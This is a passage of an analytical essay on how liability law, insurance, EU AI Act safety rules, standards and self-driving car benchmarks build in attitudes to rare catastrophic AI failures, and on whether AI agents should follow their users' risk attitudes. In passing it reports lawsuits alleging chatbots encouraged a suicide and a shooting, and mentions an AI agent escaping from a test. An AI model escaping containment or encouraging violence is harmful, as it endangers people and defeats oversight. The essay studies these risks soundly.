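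The terms of the fire-truck settlement are secret, so other deployers can't learn from it what such an accident costs. This weakens the argument that liability gives them the right price.

Courts have decided even less about chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a 14-year-old's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claim concerned its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. In another Florida case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents people suing AI companies, announced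 three more cases against OpenAI in October.

In cases like these, the result of the Hand formula depends heavily on whether the court considers one user or all users. The chance that a particular user will kill someone may be one in ten million, far too low to justify checking on that person. But across 500 million users, the same chance means about 50 killings, so a safeguard covering every user could easily be worth its cost.

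### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's new liability rules settle one of these questions by defining software, including AI, as a product. They apply to products that companies put on the EU market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states had to write the rules into national law by that date, and not all did so on time. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government hadn't yet presented a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

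The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without fault, whether they sell the software on a device or run it in the cloud. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. When courts assess what a person is entitled to expect, they must consider the public at large, including bystanders as well as users. This differs from the driver's expectations in the Florida case.

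The word "entitled" also leaves courts to judge whether people's expectations are reasonable. In the British survey described earlier, nearly two-thirds of people wouldn't use a self-driving car that was only as safe as a careful human driver. A court could decide that they are entitled to a safer car, or that they are asking too much. The directive gives no formula for this decision and doesn't specify how much a rare disaster should count against a good average safety record. Its closest guidance is that products with an especially high risk of harming people, such as life-sustaining medical devices, create "particularly high safety expectations".

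Because the directive places liability mainly on manufacturers, it mostly builds in their risk attitude. A hospital that only uses an AI system it bought isn't liable under the directive, though it may be under national negligence law. It would be liable if it had developed the system for its own use or put its name on it. Otherwise, the hospital bears the cost of a bad year only if the manufacturer includes it in the price.

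People hurt by AI can find it very hard to prove their claims, especially when the harms are scattered, as the steady system's are. The directive should make this easier. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, claimants only have to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely, without explaining how the AI works. A court can also find a product defective if another product from the same production series was defective, which could help when many copies of an AI system share a flaw.

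For rare failures, the most worrying provision is probably the defence for undiscoverable defects. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect. Suppose the uneven system caused 30 harms in a bad year and averaged 3 a year overall. If this defence succeeded in more than a third of bad years, the manufacturer would expect to pay for fewer than 2 harms a year, and would do better selling that system than the steady one.

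However, the defence is narrower than it sounds. It depends on the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, and the relevant period lasts as long as the manufacturer controls the product, for example by supplying updates. Member states can also remove the defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify doing so.

The new directive also bans caps on a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect. The 1985 directive that it replaces let countries set such caps, and Germany set one of €85 million. A cap like that applies only when one defect hurts many people, so banning it increases what a manufacturer can owe in a very bad year.

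The rules don't cover some harms, including discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries the agent causes, but not for money it loses. JPMorgan, for instance, makes customers bear the losses from its AI agent. People can sue over these harms under other laws, but they usually have to prove fault or a breach of contract.

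A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier, including claims against deployers. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. A centre-right member, Arba Kokalari, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, was already a full rulebook. The AI Act can prevent some accidents, but safety rules don't by themselves compensate people hurt in the accidents that still happen.

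Harm during testing is another gap. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents involving AI agents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm before a system goes on sale. The product rules start to apply when a company supplies a system or first puts it into commercial use, so they may not cover an agent that escapes from a test.

### Firms that can't pay for a bad year

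Every liability rule is weaker when the injurer can't pay. Suppose again that the uneven system's bad year brings 30 harms. It then causes 3 a year on average, so even a risk-neutral chooser would prefer the steady system, which causes 2. A firm that could pay for all 30 would choose the steady system. A firm whose assets cover only 10 harms loses the same amount whether it causes 10 or 30, so with the uneven system it expects to pay for 0.1 × 10 = 1 harm a year. It chooses that system because it would expect to pay for 2 harms a year with the steady one.

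Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. In this example, it affects any firm that can pay for fewer than 20 harms, and the size of the disaster makes no difference. If a bad year caused 3,000 harms, the smaller firm would still pay for only 10.

Even a firm that is clearly risk-averse about its own money can choose the system that a risk-neutral victim would reject. With r(p) = p², the firm gives the bad year 19% of the weight and treats the uneven system as costing 1.9 harms, which is still less than 2.

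A firm that expects future profits has more reason to be careful, because bankruptcy would end them. In the example, a risk-neutral firm would choose the steady system if the profits it stood to lose were worth more than 10 harms. An established hospital group probably meets that condition, but a start-up with one product and little cash may not.

The EU directive does little about this problem. It allows but doesn't require member states to compensate victims of insolvent firms through special schemes, preferably without public money. It doesn't require manufacturers to buy insurance either.

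### How an insurer's caution decides

The usual remedy for firms that can't pay for the harm they cause is compulsory insurance, like that required of car owners. An insurer charges at least the average cost of claims and normally adds a loading, an extra charge for its expenses and the risk it takes on. One textbook method bases the loading on the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the yearly cost of claims varies around its average.

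For the original uneven system, with 18 harms in its bad year, the standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9) × 18 = 5.4 harms. If the insurer adds a tenth of that to the expected 1.8 harms, the premium is 1.8 + 0.54 = 2.34. The steady system costs the same every year, so the insurer adds nothing and its premium is 2. Even a risk-neutral hospital would choose the steady system, because the insurer's caution is part of the price. It would do so at any loading above about 3.7% of the standard deviation.

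The table shows what a firm expects to pay each year, measured in harms. In the last row, the firm has nothing left to pay for harms above the policy's limit.

| Who pays | Steady system | Uneven, 18 harms in a bad year | Uneven, 30 harms in a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm that can pay for everything | 2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| A firm with assets for 10 harms | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| An insurer that covers everything | 2 | 2.34 | 3.9 |
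| An insurer that covers up to 10 harms | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Full insurance solves the problem of limited assets, but a policy with a low limit brings it back. If the policy covers at most 10 harms, the firm again chooses the uneven system despite the insurer's loading, even when that system causes 30 harms in a bad year.

The insurer also has to know about the bad year. If it set premiums from the past three years of claims, it would see no bad year with the uneven system 73% of the time, and would then charge far too little.

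How cautious an insurer needs to be depends on whether its customers have bad years at the same time. If it covers eight hospitals whose bad years are independent, and adds a loading of a tenth of the standard deviation of its total claims, each hospital's share of the loading falls from 0.54 to 0.19. The premium is then 1.99, which makes the uneven system slightly cheaper. But if all eight use the same model and one flaw can affect them all, covering more hospitals doesn't reduce each one's loading, and each premium stays at 2.34.

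### Insurers that exclude AI

Shared flaws are one reason some insurers don't want to cover AI. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions that let an insurer remove injuries and damage connected with generative AI from a business's general liability policy. The *Financial Times* had reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley were asking US regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could handle a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

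An insurer may exclude a risk because it is extremely risk-averse or because it doesn't know how large the risk is. If it can't tell whether the chance of a bad year is 1% or 20%, it can't set a sensible premium, even if it is risk-neutral. Better evidence would persuade that insurer to offer cover again, but an insurer worried that a shared flaw could cause many claims at once would also need a limit on its total losses.

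Other insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers legal claims and other losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. An insurer that sells this cover has a strong reason to test a system before insuring it, and to look for the rare failures that a hospital's short pilot would miss.

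An exclusion reflects the insurer's caution, but it can lead a deployer that can't get this kind of cover to take more risk. A clinic that must have insurance to operate may give up the AI system, but one that can legally operate uninsured will pay for harms only until its money runs out. If its assets cover 10 harms, the second row of the table applies, and the uneven system is cheaper however bad that system's bad year becomes.

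## What risk attitude do standards and safety rules build in?

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, while safety rules determine beforehand which systems the company may sell. Under Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act, a company may sell a "high-risk" system, such as one that sorts job applications or assesses credit, only if the residual risk is "judged to be acceptable".

Article 9(5) doesn't specify who judges, but the duty falls on the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name), so in practice the provider judges. A hospital can refuse to buy the system, but otherwise it accepts the provider's judgement.

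The Act also defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but gives no formula for combining them. Providers can therefore follow this definition, like NIST's similar one, whether they are risk-neutral or give extra weight to a bad year.

### From "as far as possible" to "technically feasible"

The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, looked stricter. It too required someone to judge the residual risk acceptable, but it also required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Fraser and Bello y Villarino criticised this wording in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), while the EU's institutions were still negotiating. They argued that a provider can always add one more safety measure, so a rule that ignores cost sets no point at which providers can stop.

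They preferred the European Parliament's version, in which the residual risk had to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". Providers would have had to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", involving experts and outside stakeholders when relevant.

The final Act kept "technically feasible" but left out "reasonably" and the outside stakeholders. A separate paragraph limits the provider's duties to risks it can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Legal scholars disagree about whether these provisions allow a provider to weigh the cost of a safety measure against its benefit. Some think dropping "as far as possible" made this permissible. But many measures are technically feasible and very expensive, so a strict reader could take the new phrase to mean much the same as the old one.

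### Three rules for when to stop

The dispute is about three rules that engineers and regulators already use in other fields. "As far as possible", read literally, requires every measure that reduces risk, whatever it costs. "As low as reasonably practicable", a rule from British safety law, lets a company skip a measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A cost-benefit rule requires a measure only if its benefit exceeds its cost.

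The monitor that prevents the uneven system's bad years saves $1.8 million a year on average, at $1 million per harm. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the limit is $5.4 million.

| Yearly cost of the monitor | Cost-benefit | As low as reasonably practicable | As far as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million | required | required | required |
| $2.5 million | not required | required | required |
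| $10 million | not required | not required | required |

The rules differ in how much money a company must give up for safety, which is not the same as differing in risk attitude. With the same factor of three, a company would have to spend up to $6 million a year to eliminate the steady system's 2 harms, compared with $5.4 million for the uneven system's 1.8. The rule demands a lot of spending on safety but still treats the steady system as worse. A chooser with the risk function r(p) = p² would instead pay up to $3.42 million to eliminate the uneven system's harms and only $2 million for the steady system's, which are certain and so involve no gamble.

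The middle rule becomes risk-averse if the factor grows with the size of the disaster. A regulator might use a factor of 2 for years with a few harms and 5 for years with more than ten. A company would then have to spend up to $4 million on the steady system and $9 million on the uneven one. Fraser and Bello y Villarino report that some risk managers increase the factor for greater risks, and they think this suits AI because some of its worst risks are very unlikely. Somebody still has to choose how fast the factor grows, and that choice determines how risk-averse the rule is.

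Even a requirement to reduce risk "as far as possible" doesn't specify a risk attitude. Redesigning the steady system into the uneven one would lower the average harm but add a rare bad year. Whether that counts as reducing the risk depends on how much weight the bad year gets.

A safety measure can also make a product less useful. An electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with electric current, is safer at lower power but doesn't work if the power is too low. The EU's rules for medical devices therefore define reducing risk "as far as possible" as reducing it as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. The AI Act's first draft borrowed the phrase from those rules but left out the definition.

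### Medical devices: the manufacturer writes the policy

ISO 14971, the main international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, also sets no acceptable level of risk. It requires the manufacturer's top management to adopt a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, taking account of regulations, the state of the art and stakeholders' known concerns. The manufacturer writes this policy, though patients' views can inform it.

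In 2010 the European Commission tried to limit this discretion. It objected that the standard treated "as far as possible" as if it meant "as low as reasonably practicable", which let manufacturers consider cost. ISO, which publishes the standard, then worked with the Commission to clarify that in Europe manufacturers had to reduce every risk as far as possible, regardless of economic considerations.

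According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, the organisations that certify devices then complained that nobody knew where to stop. Some consultants told manufacturers that if they wanted to consider costs, "you should create a separate document for that purpose". This doesn't show what most manufacturers did, but it suggests that a rule against weighing costs can lead manufacturers to weigh them in private, where neither regulators nor patients can question their reasoning.

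### What the draft AI standard leaves to the provider

A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, is writing a risk-management standard for the AI Act, known in draft as prEN 18228. Like the medical standard, the May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable but specifies no acceptable level. The German engineering association VDE explains in *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026) that the provider assesses the overall residual risk after taking all its safety measures, and may not sell the system if that risk is unacceptable. Unlike makers of medical devices under ISO 14971, AI providers must also decide when risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, are acceptable.

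Objective criteria can still reflect very different risk attitudes. As with a buyer's scoring rules, a limit on average harm can rule out the steady system, while a limit on harm in any one year can rule out the uneven one. Regulators can use data to check whether a system meets either limit, but data alone can't settle which limit to use.

The draft does usefully restrict the provider. It covers risks to people's health, safety and rights, and expressly excludes risks to the organisation itself. A provider that follows it can't reject a safer system merely because that system's failures would bring more lawsuits, as the hospital in Lehner and Yeo's model does. This distinction also mattered to the European Commission. It ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, couldn't serve for the Act's rules on quality management, partly because "risk" means different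 things in the standard and the Act.

The draft also makes providers evaluate both each risk separately and the overall residual risk. Suppose a system has nine hazards, each with a one-in-ten chance of causing 2 harms in a year. Each might be judged minor on its own. But if a single flaw triggers all nine at once, the result is the uneven system, with a one-in-ten chance of 18 harms. An overall evaluation can catch this, but only if the provider checks whether the hazards share a cause.

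### Who should settle it?

Companies don't have to follow the standard, but they will have a strong reason to. Once the Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a provider who follows it complies with the matching parts of the Act.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that standards bodies lack the legitimacy to decide how much risk society should accept. This decision is a political judgement about whose interests matter and how much, but most members of these bodies are technology insiders with little experience of human rights. The bodies also rely on the "state of the art", which the draft standard defines largely as what people currently accept as good practice. If the largest companies set that practice, competition between them can lower it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google, which announced in 2023 that it would "recalibrate"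 the level of AI risk it accepted to avoid falling behind OpenAI. They want regulators to give more guidance and the people affected to have a say.

In principle, anyone with an interest can help write standards. But the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) found that most of the experts consulted for it thought civil society groups faced prohibitive barriers, including the time required, the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry.

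The extent of industry's dominance over the AI committee is disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, identified 143 members in *Bias baked in* (2025). Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). In questions to the European Commission (2025), the group put academics at 16% and civil society at 9%.

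The European Commission later cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. But only 146 of the 195 eligible people answered that survey, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The two counts may also classify consultants differently. Companies alone account for 38% of the campaign group's count, so both claims could be true if most consultants described themselves as independent.

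Outsiders can't easily check who employs the committee's experts, because its online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. The convenor of the group drafting the risk-management standard comes from Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, so the largest technology companies don't run that group. But small providers may share the large companies' interest in cheap compliance.

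The best argument for using a standards committee anyway is expertise. The committee needs people who know whether a monitor would catch a flaw, and many of them work for AI companies. The European Commission rejected strict conflict-of-interest rules for this reason, since they would exclude anyone whose employer provides AI systems. This is a reason to let industry describe the risks and the available safety measures, but not to think that engineers are better than patients at deciding how much weight a year with 18 harms deserves.

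A common standard should also make providers consistent, so that a hospital in Lisbon and one in Warsaw can expect the same level of safety. The draft can't achieve this because it standardises the procedure but leaves the risk attitude to each company, so two providers could both follow it and reach opposite conclusions about the uneven system. This partly answers the complaint that a committee is making a political decision, but only by leaving most of that decision to companies, which have even less right to make it.

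Standards have also been slow. In early 2026 national standards bodies voted down the first draft of a related standard on quality management, which attracted 1,288 comments. The final version has since come out, but Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists the risk-management standard as still under development. Germany's public consultation on the risk-management standard closed on 11 November 2026 (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026).

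Meanwhile, the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives the standards committee time to finish. Until those dates, Article 9 does not require providers to judge residual risk acceptable.

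Public bodies keep some control over standards. The Commission can refuse to approve a finished standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to an approved one. The European Ombudsman (2025), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, observed that standards bodies have to make broad discretionary choices as well as technical ones. Her November 2026 decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards, though she urged it to press for more openness.

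That review may not achieve much on risk attitude. The Commission checks a standard against the Act, which doesn't specify how cautious a provider should be, so it would have little to object to in a standard that also leaves this out.

### How safe must a self-driving car be to go on sale?

Rules for self-driving cars come closer to specifying a level of safety. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and making Britain's roads safer than they would be without those vehicles.

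Germany's ethics commission on automated driving proposed a different benchmark in 2017, a "positive balance of risks". The idea, now usually called positive risk balance, is that self-driving cars should cause less harm overall than human drivers do. (Stricter versions add a safety margin, and looser ones require only that harm doesn't increase.)

Human drivers include drunk, tired and distracted ones, so a careful and competent driver is much harder to beat than the average one. In a hypothetical city, human drivers seriously injure 100 people a year but would injure only 60 if they all drove carefully and competently. A self-driving fleet that made the same journeys and seriously injured 80 people a year would have a positive risk balance but fail the British benchmark of the careful and competent driver. Most people in the British survey described earlier wanted a stricter standard than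 either of these.

Total harm can also fall while one group becomes less safe. For example, the fleet might protect its passengers very well but be worse than human drivers at noticing pedestrians.

| Serious injuries a year | Human drivers | Self-driving fleet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | −20 |

The fleet prevents 20 injuries a year and raises the danger to pedestrians by half. A pedestrian who never travels by car gains nothing in return and has reason to object even if they are risk-neutral, because their own average outcome is worse. The careful-driver benchmark doesn't necessarily prevent this either, since a regulator could measure a car's "level of safety" by its total injuries.

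Risk attitude matters when the fleet's bad outcomes cluster. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes independently, so a city's yearly total stays fairly close to 100, but a fleet runs the same software in every car. Suppose it injures 40 people in nine years out of ten, and 440 in the tenth, when an update goes wrong. The average is still 80, so the fleet still has a positive risk balance. But a chooser with r(p) = p² would treat it as equivalent to 116 injuries a year and keep the human drivers. Positive risk balance, applied to averages, is a risk-neutral rule, although people usually present it as a minimum safety standard that everyone can accept.

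### Koopman's objection, and the cost of waiting

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, argues that a positive risk balance isn't enough. He objects to shifting risk onto vulnerable people such as pedestrians, even when the total falls. He also thinks a self-driving car should have to avoid negligent driving in each situation. A court wouldn't excuse a human driver for running a red light and hitting someone just because the driver had prevented several crashes earlier that year, and Koopman sees no reason to excuse a company on those grounds.

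He also doubts that companies can show a positive risk balance before they launch. Americans drive nearly 100 million miles for each road death, so a company's fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death for the company to be 95% confident that it does better. The company can measure injuries much sooner, but a good record on common accidents is weak evidence about the worst ones, as with Cruise's figures. At launch, the claim that a fleet will save lives is therefore partly a forecast, made by a company that wants to sell the fleet.

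The main reply is that people keep dying while regulators wait. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation modelled the effects of allowing self-driving cars in the US once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, rather than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them early saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands over several decades.

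Suppose engineers in the imaginary city need five years to fix the problem with pedestrians, whether or not the cars are already on the road. Keeping the cars off the road until then would spare 50 pedestrians from serious injury, but 150 more people in vehicles would be seriously injured, a net increase of 100.

This is a strong argument against demanding near-perfection, but it addresses only some of Koopman's points. Kalra and Groves assume that the cars are 10% safer at launch, which a company can't yet prove. If the cars were instead 10% more dangerous, an early launch would cause additional deaths until somebody noticed.

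The total of 100 also doesn't resolve the 50 pedestrians' objection that they would be hurt so that other people could travel more safely. A regulator can sometimes avoid choosing between them and the passengers. It could allow the fleet immediately on motorways, where there are hardly any pedestrians, and keep it off busy streets until the company has fixed the problem. The city would get part of the benefit without the extra injuries to pedestrians, but passengers on busy streets would have to wait for safer travel.

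## Should an AI system follow its user's risk attitude or be risk-neutral?

Safety rules set one standard for every user, but software can take different risks for different people. An AI travel assistant could order a taxi three hours before a cautious traveller's flight and one hour before a bolder traveller's. A deployer may have to choose between a system that adapts to each user's risk attitude and one that treats everybody alike. A company whose software makes the same choice thousands of times can predict the combined result, which will usually be better if every copy is risk-neutral, although adapting to each user seems more respectful.

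### Three ways to take a risk for someone else

Thoma's patient, from the first section, can either lose 2 years of life for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 18. Suppose a doctor has to choose for this patient and knows the patient is cautious. The doctor and the patient agree on the probabilities and on how much each year is worth.

*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* sets out three views of which risk attitude the doctor may apply. On the permissive view, the doctor may apply any reasonable risk attitude, including the doctor's own. On the required view, the doctor must apply one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality, whatever the doctor or the patient prefers. On the deferential view, the doctor must choose as the patient would.

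One argument for deferring to a patient's risk attitude is that it helps determine which option is in the patient's interests, so the certain loss may be better for a cautious patient even if it is worse for a risk-neutral one. Another argument, based on autonomy, is that a doctor who overrides the patient's risk attitude for the patient's own good is being paternalistic, even if the gamble pays off.

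The philosopher Luc Bovens defends some freedom for the doctor, who has to live with the result and may reasonably refuse to let a terrible outcome happen "on my watch". Thoma doubts this defense. The distress would be the doctor's own, so a choice made to avoid it isn't made purely for the patient. And if the doctor may choose the risk attitude, it's unclear why only extra caution would be acceptable, and why a bold doctor couldn't take risks with a cautious patient's life.

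People's behaviour gives the permissive view a little support. Polman and Wu's meta-analysis found little relationship between what people predicted others would choose and what they chose on those others' behalf. So either deference isn't a duty or people regularly neglect that duty, and such neglect wouldn't be surprising.

Philosophers mostly defend the required view for cases where nobody knows the patient's attitude, and some results about groups also favour using a single attitude. Health economists often apply a version of this view. They score treatments in quality-adjusted life-years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. They usually work out these scores from people's views about outcomes that are certain, then recommend the treatment with the highest average score, which applies a risk-neutral attitude to every patient. This is practical because nobody has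 to measure anyone's risk attitude, but a cautious patient can end up with a gamble they would have refused.

### Does a cautious person value the chances themselves?

Suppose the doctor takes the gamble for the cautious patient and it succeeds, so the patient loses no years. Has the patient lost anything?

On Buchak's account, a risk attitude is only a way of pursuing what one wants. The patient wanted as many years as possible and got them, so the answer is no. Stefánsson and Richard Bradley think that people can also care about chances for their own sake. If this patient does, the doctor imposed a 10% chance of disaster that the patient objected to, and the lucky result doesn't undo that.

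The case for deference is much stronger if Stefánsson and Bradley are right. Doctors have reason to respect what patients value, for example when a patient would rather be in some pain than be drowsy. If the patient values safety in the same way, doctors have the same reason to respect that preference.

If a risk attitude is only a method, those reasons are weaker. Thoma imagines a shopper who always takes the left-hand one of two identical lettuces. A friend who shops for her does her no wrong by taking the right-hand one. More is at stake in the medical gamble, though, because the lettuces are equally good and a person who gambles can lose 18 years. A person's caution may also be part of their character, or a decision they have made about how to live. Even then, they may be happy for someone bolder to act for them.

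People may have risk attitudes of both kinds, and Thoma warns that the two kinds would be hard to tell apart. A deployer could ask users the simpler question of whether they would want someone choosing for them to be as cautious as they are. Surveys of risk attitudes usually cover only what people would choose for themselves.

### Proxies and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues apply these views to AI agents, software that acts for a user with little supervision. They describe two models. A proxy agent represents its user, as a lawyer does, and copies the user's risk attitude. An off-the-shelf tool is only a means to a good result, so its developer sets or tightly limits its risk attitude.

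An assistant that sends emails in someone's name should probably be a proxy, because other people will assume its decisions are the user's own. A travel assistant could be a proxy or a tool. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine two travellers, Pat and Matt, who hate waiting at airports equally and hate missing flights equally. Pat arrives three hours early and Matt arrives one hour early. A proxy would copy these habits. A tool might have both arrive at whatever time has worked best for past travellers, or it might come in a few versions, with published figures on how often each version's users miss flights and how long they wait.

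Retirement funds already work like the second kind of tool. In an illustration from the broker Charles Schwab, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 would have grown to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio, with a maximum loss of 14%, and to about $892,000 in an aggressive one, with a maximum loss of 44%. Savers can choose between these without knowing what a risk function is, and the experts who design the menu leave out the most extreme portfolios.

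A developer could also mix the two models by letting an agent copy its user's risk attitude except where that attitude is unreasonable, or by starting every agent at the same default and letting it move part of the way towards its user's attitude. These arrangements divide responsibility differently, because the more closely an agent copies its user, the easier it is to treat its choices as the user's own.

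A proxy needs a good measurement of the user's risk attitude, and existing tests often disagree with one another. It can also draw the wrong conclusion from accurate answers. For example, if an investment agent asks for approval of every trade, a cautious user may reward it for safe trades and retire with far less money. That can be a bad result even by the standards of someone cautious about retirement.

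Zhao's argument about long series of decisions applies here. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that many people would refuse one coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750 but accept 100 of them. An agent that makes hundreds of small, independent choices for one person should therefore be close to risk-neutral about each of them, even if that person is cautious about the total. The harder cases are choices that each user faces once but the developer's software makes repeatedly across many users.

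### One rescue or a hundred?

In such cases the developer has to decide whose choice the software is making. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. An AI system could act for what Thoma calls low-level agents, meaning the individual users or the people who made these choices before AI did. It could instead act for high-level agents, such as designers and regulators, who can control many copies of the system at once.

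Thoma's main example is an AI system that coordinates rescues. Two accidents happen at the same time, and there is only one team. It can save one person for certain at the first accident, or go to the second, where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, but a human coordinator who chose to save one for certain would be neither irrational nor immoral. Someone with the risk function r(p) = p² would make that choice, because they would value the gamble the same as saving 0.75 people.

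Now suppose a designer has to choose in advance for 100 such rescues whose outcomes are independent. Always taking the safe option saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance of saving fewer than 100 at under 0.5% (it is about 1 in 2,300). Refusing to gamble therefore looks unreasonably cautious. Even the chooser with r(p) = p² would now gamble, since they would consider the 100 gambles together as good as saving 142 people for certain.

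The same thing happens with self-driving cars. A car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance that a car behind will crash into it, killing the two people in that car. Thoma expects many drivers to stay in lane, to rule out two deaths. But over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane kills 300 people on average, while changing lanes kills 200 on average and has less than a 1% chance of killing more than 250.

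The driver and the designer are both being consistent, because the driver faces one choice and the designer faces 100,000. But the car can follow only one of their preferences. Engineers usually settle the matter without discussing it, by specifying what the system should achieve and then training it to get the best average result, which is the designer's answer. A deployer who buys an ordinary system accepts that answer too.

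### Should the user or the designer prevail?

If society holds users responsible for what a system does, it seems unfair to give them a system whose choices make sense only across thousands of other people's cases. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Uber had disabled one automatic braking system and was using another that waited a second before braking hard, partly to avoid false alarms. Uber made that trade-off, but prosecutors charged only the woman supervising the car. Investigators found that her distraction was the probable cause, and also criticised Uber's safety culture. Users are also closer to the harm. The designer of a self-driving car sees a crash as a statistic, while the owner may have to watch the car hit someone and remember it for years.

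On the other side, designers determine the results of thousands of choices, and building in each user's caution means accepting deaths that they can predict. Thoma also draws on an argument about luck. Few cars will ever meet a stumbling pedestrian, and the owner of one that does has done nothing different from the other owners. This is a reason to hold the company responsible, and so to judge the choice from the company's point of view. But doing so gives companies and governments control over choices that millions of people used to make separately. Thoma doesn't think either answer is obviously right and suggests that the right one may vary with the context.

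In the rescue example, the victims' point of view also supports the designer's answer.

Suppose each accident has three victims, and nobody knows beforehand who will be in which. The safe option saves one of the six, so each person has a 17% chance of rescue. The gamble raises that to 25%. Each victim either lives or dies, so every risk attitude favours the higher chance, even in a single rescue. Caution mainly spares the coordinator the experience of saving nobody. But once people know where they are, the person whom the safe option is sure to save has an obvious reason to object to the gamble.

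### When repetition doesn't help

Repeating a gamble quickly makes it likely to beat the safe option only when the gamble has a much better average. Thoma also considers a version in which the second accident offers a 34% chance of saving three people, an average of 1.02. After 100 independent rescues, the gamble still has about a 46% chance of having saved fewer than the 100 people the safe option would save. Reducing that chance to 1% would take roughly 27,000 rescues.

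More seriously, the argument assumes that the outcomes are independent, as Thoma acknowledges. If all 100 rescue centres use the same software and a single flaw would make it fail at all of them, the designer is choosing between saving 100 people for certain and a 50% chance of saving 300. The second option still saves 150 people on average, but repeating the choice across centres doesn't reduce the risk.

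In an intermediate case, several suppliers provide the software. Each supplier's software works in all the centres that use it or in none, independently of the other suppliers' software.

| Suppliers | Centres per supplier | Chance of saving fewer than 100 | Value of gambling with r(p) = p², in certain rescues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.04% | 142 |
| 10 | 10 | 17% | 124 |
| 2 | 50 | 25% | 94 |
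| 1 | 100 | 50% | 75 |

The cautious chooser gambles when there are ten suppliers but takes the safe option when there are two. So a designer who controls thousands of copies can have as much reason to be cautious as a single user.

The source of the uncertainty determines which row a real system resembles. If the gamble fails half the time because some roads are blocked, each rescue is close to a separate coin flip. If the 50% reflects doubt about whether the software can find victims at all, a single coin flip decides the outcome for all 100 centres. Most deployed systems face both kinds. Their everyday mistakes largely average out, but a faulty update or a successful attack can affect every copy at once.

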